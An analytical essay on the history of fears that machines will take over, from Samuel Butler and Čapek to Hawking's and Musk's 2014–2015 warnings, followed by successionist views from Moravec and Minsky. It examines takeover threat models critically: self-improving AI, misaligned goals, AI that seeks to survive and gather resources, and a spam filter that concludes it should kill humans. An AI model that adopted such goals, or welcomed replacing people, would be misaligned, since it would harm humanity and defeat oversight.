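# The recurring alarm over computers taking over, and the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk

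## The recurring argument over machines taking over

People have long argued over whether machines will one day displace humans as the leading intelligence on Earth, and whether to welcome that, prevent it or ignore it. In *The Myth Of AI*, published in November 2014, the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote that the argument tends to start when one figure announces that computers will take over and that this is good, because people have had their chance. Others then reply in horror that the computers must be stopped. Lanier (2014) named the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as the latest to take the second position, and said that both camps share a myth.

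### Terms

Takeover means that machines, instead of humans, decide what happens to humanity. It need not be violent. If machines fed and housed people but overruled their decisions, people would have lost control as surely as if they had been conquered. An existential threat is something that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, though people disagree about whether comfortable subjection would count as ruin. Succession is the replacement of humanity by machines as the leading intelligence, and successionists welcome it.

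Hawking's term "full AI" means artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses humans in all areas, which others call artificial general intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A machine that only equalled a competent person at every task would be full AI but not superintelligent, so many arguments for a coming takeover need an extra step. This is usually an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly become more capable by improving their own design.

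Techno-utopians expect technology to bring a far better world, and techno-pessimists expect it to bring disaster. The German inventor John Adolphus Etzler was a techno-utopian before the word existed. In 1833 he promised that within ten years machines running on wind, waves, tides and sunlight could free everyone from work. He assumed that the machines would multiply tenfold a year by making more of themselves. The emigration society he co-founded sent over 200 people to Venezuela to begin, and at least 23 of them died, according to the *Afterword* (2024) to a history of self-reproducing machines by the researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin. Etzler never thought that the machines would rule anyone. The two labels fit Lanier's two camps poorly because what technology will do to the world is a separate question from who will end up in charge of it.

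### Samuel Butler's three answers

The dispute is older than computers. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, a novelist and future British prime minister, had the narrator of *Coningsby* marvel at machines making machines in industrial Manchester. Taylor and Dorin recount in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history, that Samuel Butler (1835–1902), a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) shortly after reaching the colony. Butler combined Darwin's ideas with the idea of machines making machines in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter published under the pseudonym Cellarius in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863.

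Butler begins the letter, now in his *Canterbury Pieces*, by contrasting the rapid advance of machinery, from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, with the very slow change in animals and plants. People keep the machines that serve them, and Butler thought this did for machines what natural selection does for living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected that power to become for machines what intellect is for humans. Eventually, he thought, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

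Butler did not at first present this as a calamity. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, so they would have reason to be kind, and people might live better in captivity than in their "present wild state". But that reason would last only as long as machines needed people, and Butler himself saw that the need might end. Machines already helped to make machines, and one day they might manage without human help, though he thought that day very remote.

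He then reversed course. More people every day were spending their lives tending machines, he wrote, and machine supremacy was only a question of time, so humanity should declare "war to the death" and destroy every machine. Anyone who objected that this was impossible, he argued, proved that human servitude had already begun. This one letter contains the views of both of Lanier's speakers. Its last argument is neat but proves little, because people can depend on machines without being ruled by them.

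Two years later Butler, by then back in England, attacked the letter himself. *The Press* printed his reply, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), on 29 July 1865. In it he wrote that "a previous correspondent", whom he did not identify as himself, had been wrong to treat machines as creatures in their own right and to expect their triumph. He now argued that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book holds a man's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. On this view, a takeover by machines makes about as much sense as a takeover by one's own hands. Butler still saw a division between people, and remarked, half joking, that a rich man who can attach a steamship to himself is a more highly organised being than a poor man who cannot.

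In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler set the two views against each other. The narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that long ago persuaded the people of an imaginary country to give up machinery. As *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) summarises the treatise's argument, machines are parasites that live off the human preference for material over spiritual interests, and humans put enormous labour into making them breed better. It does not matter that no single machine can copy itself, because other machines produce nearly every machine. Butler compared this to the division of labour in an ant colony, where only some members reproduce.

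Butler's *The Machines*, the closing chapter on the subject, presents a treatise's answers to objections. To the objection that a steam engine has no will, the treatise answers that the engine's driver has none either, because he works for food and warmth, just as the engine does. It concedes that giving up steam would now be terrible, as if the population had suddenly doubled with no more to eat. People must therefore choose, it argues, between much suffering now and being gradually superseded.

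He also reports the case for giving in, which is that the machines will need us and will therefore treat us well. Butler had made this case himself in 1863, partly in the same words. Its supporters add that the change will come too gradually to shock anyone, and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. He does not refute this, but says that he has nothing in common with people who can argue this way, and that he shrinks with horror from the idea that anything could surpass his race. This is a weak argument, but it shows where the disagreement lies. If machine rule would be pleasant, the objection to it has to rest on what people value rather than on what they would suffer.

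A second Erewhonian writer replies with the theory that machines are limbs, but loses the argument. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the preceding 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after several years of arguing over whether to save a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country. Taylor and Dorin also attribute to Butler the fear that machines would even out human abilities until the body degenerated, but in the novel the defender of machines holds this fear.

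Commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to mock it. In a preface of 1872, he regretted that some reviewers had taken the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin. In the preface of 1901, he wrote that his second newspaper article, which treated machines as limbs, had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he thought quite sound. This is some evidence that he took the idea of machines as limbs more seriously than the call for war to the death against them. The Marginalian (2022), a literary website, places him outside the division between techno-utopians and techno-dystopians, and the texts support this. People who cite Butler as the first prophet of machine takeover are relying on only one of the views he voiced.

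### From Butler to the pulp magazines

The novelist George Eliot took up the subject in 1879 with a short dialogue in which machines learn to repair and reproduce themselves, put even the cleverest people out of work and finally inherit the planet. Her machines are not conscious, and they carry on something like speeches and discussions with no conscious being to hear them. This is a bleaker prospect than Butler's serene and virtuous successors, and a difficulty for anyone who would welcome machines as our successors.

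The Czech writer Karel Čapek brought the revolt to the stage in *R.U.R.* (1920). A factory mass-produces artificial workers from biochemical parts, leaving out feelings and the ability to reproduce as superfluous. One of the factory's scientists gives some of them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters. When the factory is besieged, the people inside can bargain only with the secret formula that the robots need to avoid dying out. According to *RUR*, an online guide to the play, Helena burns the formula in the hope of halting the spread of economic and political collapse, and the robots kill everyone except a man who still works with his hands. Taylor and Dorin note that, of the writers they survey, only Čapek gave much thought to humans controlling how machines multiply. Most of the others thought the process inevitable. In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929),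 Taylor and Dorin write in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, only a war disastrous enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented the takeover.

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their body parts with synthetic ones until "mechanical man" continued the line of evolution and normal man became a dead end. The successors in this account used to be human, so nobody seizes power, and Bernal expected people to keep artificial life from evolving freely except in experiments. He thought the main obstacle was human psychology, including the hatred that mechanisation had already aroused. He also thought humanity might split into two races, one living closer to nature.

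The American science fiction writer John W. Campbell wrote two versions of the machine takeover story within three years, with opposite endings. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans and intelligent machines live together in peace until invaders from another solar system attack. The machines design a cleverer machine, which designs another, and the last in the series drives the invaders off, but by then humanity is gone. The last two people console themselves that the machines are their children. In "The Machine" (1935), a thinking machine looks after a people so thoroughly that they decline and begin to worship it, and it leaves the planet so that they can learn to manage alone.

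### How common the fear was

Taylor and Dorin found that the fear of machines displacing humankind as the dominant intelligent species is the most prominent theme in this early literature. In *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of their 2020 book, they softened this to "perhaps the most prominent". They also found that the hopeful writers were seldom hopeful throughout. Butler, Wright, Campbell and Bernal all proposed some friendly alliance between humans and machines but described worse outcomes elsewhere in their work. Lanier's picture of two opposed camps therefore only partly fits the early period, because the same author often expressed both views.

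The finding is Taylor and Dorin's judgement from a close reading of about a dozen authors, chosen because they wrote about machines that reproduce and evolve. Writers who imagine such machines are more likely than others to imagine them taking over. In a survey of everything written about machinery in those years, the main concern might well be wages or factory accidents.

Taylor and Dorin cautioned that they had searched mainly in English, and that they suspected a dystopian bias in works written mostly by young white men. The first caution was justified, since the works they missed include a 1916 Hungarian novel by Frigyes Karinthy. In it, Gulliver lands on a planet of musical machines that build one another in a vast factory, and he admires their method as more reliable than human reproduction. The evidence on bias is mixed. Karinthy and Etzler both admired self-reproducing machines, but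 the American pulp stories found later are as dark as anything in the original survey. In Henry Hasse's "He Who Shrank" (1936), for example, machines drive their makers off their planet.

### Chronology to 2014

Taylor and Dorin ended their survey in the 1950s, since the later history is better known. The main dates from Čapek's play to the autumn of Lanier's remark are these:

- 1920: Čapek published *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot" into English.
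- 1929: Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, gave his scheme for one or more new species to follow humanity "about an even chance" of occurring.
- 1932: Campbell published "The Last Evolution" in the magazine *Amazing Stories*.
- 1946: The US Army and the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer, to excited press coverage.
- 1951: The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.
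- 1960: Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.
- 1965: The British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion.
- 1988: The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.
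- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after it.
- 2000: Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous.
- 2009: A panel of AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of their field, and most of them doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming.
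- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the control problem, which is the problem of making a system more capable than its makers do what they want.

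## What Hawking and Musk said in 2014 and 2015

Stephen Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge and the best-known scientist of his day. Elon Musk ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Neither was an AI researcher. Between April 2014 and October 2015, each spoke about AI several times, and they both signed two open letters. Some of their claims were much stronger than others, and often they didn't call for any specific action.

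### The *Transcendence* article, April and May 2014

In April 2014 the film *Transcendence* opened, with Johnny Depp as an AI researcher. Hawking and three other scientists used the occasion to publish an article in the Huffington Post, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and possibly humanity's worst ever.

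In *Stephen Hawking*, the version of their article printed in a British newspaper on 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as signs of rapid progress. They expected all of these to seem minor compared with what the coming decades would bring. They wrote that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that creating it would be the biggest event in human history, but that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

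They sorted those risks by how soon each might arrive, starting with weapons that choose their own targets, then an economy in which AI brings great wealth and great dislocation, and finally machines that outthink people. The Independent article *Stephen Hawking* gives two reasons to take that last prospect seriously. No physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain, and machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, an idea the authors credited to I. J. Good. Such machines might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. The authors wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

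Hawking and his co-authors then imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would simply reply that the lights would be on, they wrote, yet people were treating AI in roughly that way. The comparison makes the lack of preparation vivid, but it assumes that superior AI is certain to arrive, and roughly when, which a sceptic would dispute. They said that little serious research was being done on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, and ended by urging everyone to ask what they could do now to improve the odds. They were calling for research and attention, and did not propose slowing AI down.

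The Independent changed little in the text. In the April version, as quoted in Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously*, the aliens send a text message, the four institutes are "small", and the closing appeal addresses everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". The newspaper changed the presentation more, beginning its headline with Hawking's name and mentioning nobody else in the caption under his photograph.

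The press followed that lead. When MIT News noted the Huffington Post version, it described the piece as co-authored by Tegmark and left Hawking out. After the reprint, the trade magazine Electronic Design ran *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. A discussion on the Huffington Post's video channel opened with the warning of a "famed physicist", although Tegmark was on the panel. Asaro's *Why Limitless Technology Could Be A Disaster* lists the discussion and its guests. The Swedish blogger Haggstrom remarked that The Independent made Hawking look like the front man. He would have bet that Tegmark had started and written the article, because an earlier piece by Tegmark was so similar in content and style. A commenter on the post added that Hawking's name had now reached a Swedish business daily and the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. These examples don't measure readership, but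 they fit the view that Hawking's name, more than anything new in the text, made the article news.

### Musk from June to October 2014

Musk's first widely reported remarks came in an interview with the business channel CNBC on 17 June 2014. He had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in January, and Vicarious, an American start-up. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, reported him saying that he was not after a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". Musk said the outcome could be dangerous and brought up the film *The Terminator*. Bednar, writing for the science site redOrbit, retold his point that the scientists in the film did not expect to build a killing machine. Musk asked only that people be careful. He did not explain why AI in particular should turn out this way, and his point is a reason for caution about any powerful invention.

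The next statements were two Twitter posts by Musk. The first recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reproduces the post with the time 10:33 p.m. on 2 August 2014. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* gives the date as 3 August, which it already was in other time zones. In the second post, Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and then has nothing more to do.

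The two posts express different fears. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about AI killing people, while the boot loader post is about machines succeeding humanity and making it irrelevant, which could happen without anyone dying. Musk left the arguments for both claims to Bostrom's book.

Musk came closer to an argument in early October, in a conversation with the writer Walter Isaacson at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports that he described the danger as a machine that repeatedly improves itself and has a utility function, the quantity it works to maximise, that is harmful to people. His example was a program for deleting spam e-mail that improves itself until it concludes that the surest way to get rid of spam is to get rid of the humans who send it. He said moving to Mars would not help because the catastrophe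 would probably follow people there.

The example is deliberately absurd. Pasick's article on the August posts had quoted almost the same one from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, with an antivirus program in place of the spam filter. Armstrong called it a silly example and used it to show that for very many goals, killing everyone would count as a solution. Nobody in this story programs the machine to hate people. The argument assumes that a program clever enough to plan the end of humanity would still follow its original instruction so literally. That assumption is the weak point, and Musk did not defend it.

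Musk's most quoted remarks came on 24 October 2014, at the centenary celebration of MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics. The department's head, Jaime Peraire, interviewed him on stage (*Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*), mostly about rockets, Mars and cars. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* reports that an audience member then asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, since it might be the biggest game changer ever.

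Musk answered that people should be very careful about AI, which he guessed was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. He was coming to think that regulators should oversee the field, perhaps both nationally and internationally, so that nobody did anything very foolish. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is always sure that he can control the demon, but fails.

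Musk's demon comparison restates the control problem but gives no reason to think it can't be solved, since people in demon stories fail for the sake of the plot. But the comparison does show that he was worried about overconfident makers, which fits the request for oversight better than a wish to end the research.

Published transcripts of the answer differ on one point. In the version by Electrek (2014), a website about electric vehicles, Musk says that scientists increasingly think there should be oversight. In the versions by Live Science and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier, he gives this only as his own view. The personal version is more likely to be right, because two of the three transcripts have it and it fits the flow of the sentence better. Electrek's wording would make Musk's own inclination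 sound like a trend among experts.

A questioner then asked whether this meant no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL would be like a puppy dog compared with the AI he had in mind. He was still so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

### The deleted comment of November 2014

In November, Musk posted a comment on Edge in response to Jaron Lanier's article there, which had named him among those alarmed about AI. The comment soon vanished. Musk wrote that progress in AI, excluding narrow AI built for single tasks, was "incredibly fast" and close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He saw a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private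 Warning On AI* gives a fuller text, in which he says he was normally "super pro technology" and had never raised the issue until recent months.

Some readers doubted that Musk had written it. In the forum thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one participant guessed that a crank had e-mailed Edge in Musk's name, since "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident for him, and another pointed out that screenshots are easy to fake. But there is good evidence that the comment was genuine. According to Bednar, Musk's representatives confirmed it to John Paczkowski of the technology site Re/code. They said that Musk had e-mailed his views to Edge's founder, John Brockman, without intending them for publication, and that he planned to write something longer. SlashGear reported that a spokesperson had told Mashable the same thing about the e-mail. A participant in the forum thread posted a correction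 once the confirmation was out.

The comment is therefore Musk's own view but was not a prepared public statement. It contains his only forecast with dates in these two years, but the forecast is vague. As the thread's first post observed, "something seriously dangerous" could mean anything from another brief stock market crash like the one in 2010 to a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. Musk also asked readers to rely on what he had learned privately through his contacts. A forum participant with a technical background in AI answered that DeepMind's systems were still narrow and that the remaining hurdles would take longer than five or ten years to overcome.

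Musk wrote that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. He said they believed they could control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet. He added that this "remains to be seen" but did not call for any action.

### The BBC interview of December 2014

Hawking's most famous sentence on the subject answered a question about his own equipment. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and Intel had just built him a new system. It included software from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. The interviewer explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that this work had prompted him to ask about AI.

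Hawking replied that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported on 2 December that he then said: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be superseded. The BBC did not report him calling for any action.

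That spring's article had described both the hoped-for benefits of advanced AI and its dangers. In the BBC interview, Hawking mentioned only the benefits of existing systems. He also left out the condition that disaster would follow unless people learned to avoid the risks, although the word "could" leaves some room for it. This is the barest of his statements, which is partly why it is the easiest to remember.

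The BBC printed two replies to Hawking. Ben Medlock, a co-founder of SwiftKey, welcomed Hawking's intervention but said AI researchers had been overoptimistic since Alan Turing, and advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". Hawking had given no date, so this does not rebut his warning. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, expected full AI within a few decades. He thought nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them, but he was betting that it would be a positive force. Carpenter's doubt is more fundamental than Medlock's because it concerns what full AI would do once it existed.

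### The two open letters of 2015

In January 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded the year before. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories. The published list, which later passed 8,000 names, included the three founders of DeepMind, the research heads of Google and Microsoft, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

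The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) makes an argument that is as much economic as technical. Once a technology such as speech recognition is good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment in research and leads to further improvements. The signatories therefore thought it timely to study how to make AI benefit society as well as how to make it more capable. They asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want. They placed this research in economics, law, philosophy and computer security, as well as in AI itself. The institute attached a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), with examples of suitable projects.

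The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its strongest word for the danger is "pitfalls". The signatories mention the panel that had met at Asilomar in 2009 as a forerunner, and both chairs of that panel signed. A researcher who thought Hawking's BBC remarks were nonsense could also have signed, so the long list of names is evidence of support for safety research but only weak evidence of how many experts feared a takeover. Musk gave an equally mild reason for signing, that "AI safety is important", according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. A few days later he pledged $10 million for safety research.

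The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), is narrower and much more forceful. Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh presented it on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. This includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet certain criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets.

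The signatories argued that such weapons would be feasible within years and, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no rare or expensive materials. If any major military power pressed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and cheap mass production would follow. The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories accepted that AI could make battlefields safer in other ways. They noted that chemists and biologists had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

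*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported a day later that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 others had signed the letter. A copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives the totals as 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) described it as a letter to the United Nations, though the text names no addressee.

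This ban is the only prohibition that Hawking or Musk publicly supported in these two years, and it has little to do with machine takeover. It is meant to stop people from using obedient machines to kill or subdue other people. The 2014 article distinguished between who controls AI and whether anyone can control it, and the ban addresses only the first question.

### The Reddit answers of October 2015

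The day before the weapons letter appeared, Reddit opened a session in which anyone could ask Hawking questions. He took over two months to reply, and the archived copy, *Science AMA Series* (Hawking, 2015), is dated 8 October. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers about AI, which are the most careful account of his views from this period.

A teacher of AI complained that students kept bringing up *The Terminator*, and asked whether the real danger was just unpredictable code with no motives of its own. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and if those goals differed from ours, we would be in trouble. He compared such an AI to someone running a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any ill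 will towards ants.

Hawking did not explain in the BBC interview why a more capable machine would harm anyone, but he addressed this in two other answers. A biologist objected that living things compete because natural selection made them that way, and that a designed machine need not care about reproducing. Hawking accepted that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a very intelligent machine would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goal, because both would help it reach that goal. People whose resources it took would suffer. Hawking gave the same reply to someone who asked whether an AI would have a will to survive.

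Hawking was far more cautious about timing than Musk had been. He wrote that AI researchers had reached no consensus, and advised readers not to trust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would or would not arrive in their lifetime. He thought that when it came, it was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". He wanted the field to aim for beneficial intelligence rather than just any intelligence. Since working out how might take decades, he said the research should start at once, not the night before someone switches on the first strong AI.

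Hawking said the critical point would come when an AI became better than humans at designing AI. It could then improve itself without help, which might produce machines that exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. Another questioner asked about unemployment, and Hawking's answer was about how wealth is shared, not about machines taking control. He said that if machines produced everything people need, everyone could live in luxury, or most people could end up poor because the machines' owners had lobbied against sharing the wealth. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

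### Hawking's argument in steps

Hawking did not set out his whole argument in one place. The article of 2014 and the BBC interview together give this:

1. No physical law prevents machines from being more intelligent than human brains. The article argues for this premise, though in a single sentence about what arrangements of particles can do.
2. Such machines could redesign themselves, and do so faster and faster. The article takes this premise from Good and does not defend it.
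3. Biological evolution is slow. The article does not mention this premise, and in the interview Hawking took it for granted.
4. Therefore humans could not compete, and machines would supersede them. This conclusion comes from the interview. The article goes only as far as asking whether people could control such machines.

The first premise is hard to deny for anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system. On Reddit, Hawking added that something can clearly be more intelligent than what it came from, since humans are cleverer than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was cleverer than his parents. But many things that physics permits never get built. To argue that what is possible is also coming, the article cites recent progress and record investment, which make this plausible but don't prove it.

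Hawking was inconsistent about the second premise. In the article, an explosive transition is "possible". In the interview, he said the machine "would take off on its own", but on Reddit he returned to saying that people "may" face an intelligence explosion. The cautious versions fit his evidence better, because he offered Good's reasoning but no observed case.

The third premise is true, but it may not matter much, because people seldom compete by evolving. They have outdone other animals, and one another, with tools and organisation, which is what Samuel Butler meant when he called machines external limbs. If people could use advanced machines to keep other machines in check, or could improve themselves, the pace of biological evolution would not decide the outcome. Hawking had to assume they could do neither fast enough.

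Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they don't establish that humans and machines would compete. Pocket calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic, but they haven't superseded people. The argument also needs the premise that the machines would pursue goals that conflict with human needs, which Hawking supplied only in October 2015, with the anthill analogy and Omohundro's point about resources. This premise makes the argument stronger, but the conclusion then depends on a condition that the sentence the BBC made famous omits. Machines would supersede people if their goals were out of line with human ones, and research might prevent that mismatch.

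### What they asked for, and what the headlines said

The table gathers the requests that Hawking and Musk made, or put their names to, in 2014 and 2015.

| Request | Hawking | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI safe and beneficial | Yes, in the January 2015 letter and on Reddit, and by implication in the 2014 article | Yes, in the January 2015 letter |
| Government oversight of AI | No | Yes, tentatively, at MIT in October 2014 |
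| A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | Yes, in the July 2015 letter | Yes, in the July 2015 letter |
| A halt to AI development | No | No |

The last row counts against Lanier's grouping Hawking and Musk with people who want the computers stopped. Both men were alarmed, but neither asked anyone to stop building AI, and Musk was paying for some of it.

Several headlines overstated what Musk had said. His deleted comment mentioned neither robots nor killing, yet Business Insider covered it under *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*, and TechRadar under *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* stayed close to his words but left out the ten-year limit. After the MIT session, Live Science put "biggest existential threat" in its headline but dropped Musk's "guess"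 and "probably", and The Christian Science Monitor's headline, *Will the machines take over*, added that Musk thought so. Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, included his request for oversight in the body of the article but strengthened it into a call for an international regulatory framework.

The press reported Hawking's warnings somewhat more accurately. The BBC kept his "could", as did The Independent in "AI could be the end of humanity". In his Reddit answers, Hawking complained about the media and wrote that people should avoid ending up in the position of ants. The Independent's story on these answers was that AI could wipe out humanity because "humans will be like ants". In 2016 BBC's *Stephen Hawking* looked back on the "prophets of AI doom" and attributed the most apocalyptic vision to Hawking, a world in which robots decide that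 they no longer need us. The quotations in the BBC's 2014 report don't mention robots deciding this.

Headline writers were more accurate about the open letters. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* is a fair summary of the January letter, although the line beneath it mentions AI "beyond human control", which the letter does not. Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* is accurate about the weapons letter. The speakers were partly responsible for the difference. Each letter ends with a definite request that an editor could print, whereas Musk at MIT hesantly suggested regulation and compared developing AI to summoning a demon in the same answer, and Hawking gave the BBC a prediction without requesting anything.

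## The view that machines should succeed humanity

In August 2014 Musk said he hoped that people were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence. Successionists are less troubled by that prospect. They tend to make three claims together: that machines will inevitably succeed humans, that the world would be better for it, and that resisting is unfair favouritism towards our own species. Each claim needs its own support, because something inevitable, such as a plague, can still be bad, and people can decline a good thing without wronging anyone.

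### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its best-known image in *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, his adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989) began with evolution. For most of the history of life, genes were the only way to pass on what had worked. Nervous systems that could learn, then language, and then books and computers each passed discoveries on faster. He argued that machines that can think as well as people and design their own successors could carry on human culture without human bodies. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) welcomed this prospect, writing that our DNA would then be "out of a job" and that machines would have usurped the human race.

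Moravec also estimated when this would happen. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to calculate each one, or a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise and put the whole brain at ten trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. This estimate covers only computing power, not whether anyone would know how to program such a machine. Ten years after the book, Moravec (1998) thought his near-term forecasts had held up well, except that household robots had not arrived.

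Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar view by considering the limits of human biology. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, observed that better health care had never raised the maximum human life span much beyond 115 years. He also cited experiments suggesting that people retain about two bits a second at best, so a century of twelve-hour days would yield some three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. He expected people to replace their worn-out parts one by one, eventually including every part of the brain, until they had turned themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us", and wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

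Minsky's answer works for people who make the change. But the distinction between "us" and "them" would matter a great deal to anyone who kept their original brain. They would be living beside minds that might think a million times faster, for which half a minute could seem as long as a year.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, was franker about what would happen to those people. He described a long, comfortable retirement for humanity, paid for by taxes on robot-run companies. Humans who wanted to become machines would have to give up their legal standing and leave Earth. In space they would redesign themselves and compete with machines left over from failed companies. Any being that fell behind its neighbours would likely be eaten, and he thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth.

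When a journalist called this humanity's demise, Moravec replied that robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of adults (quoted in Platt, *Superhumanism*, 1995). But children do not normally kill their parents, and when the parents die, there are still people. The comparison depends on the machines inheriting something worth continuing. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec said that they would share our goals and values. In his 1994 essay, though, he wrote that the laws people build into machines would matter less once the machines in space started altering themselves. He hoped that decency would survive because immortals benefit from a good reputation. That gives the machines a reason to be decent to one another, but a weaker reason to be decent to humans with nothing to trade.

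### Whether succession is inevitable

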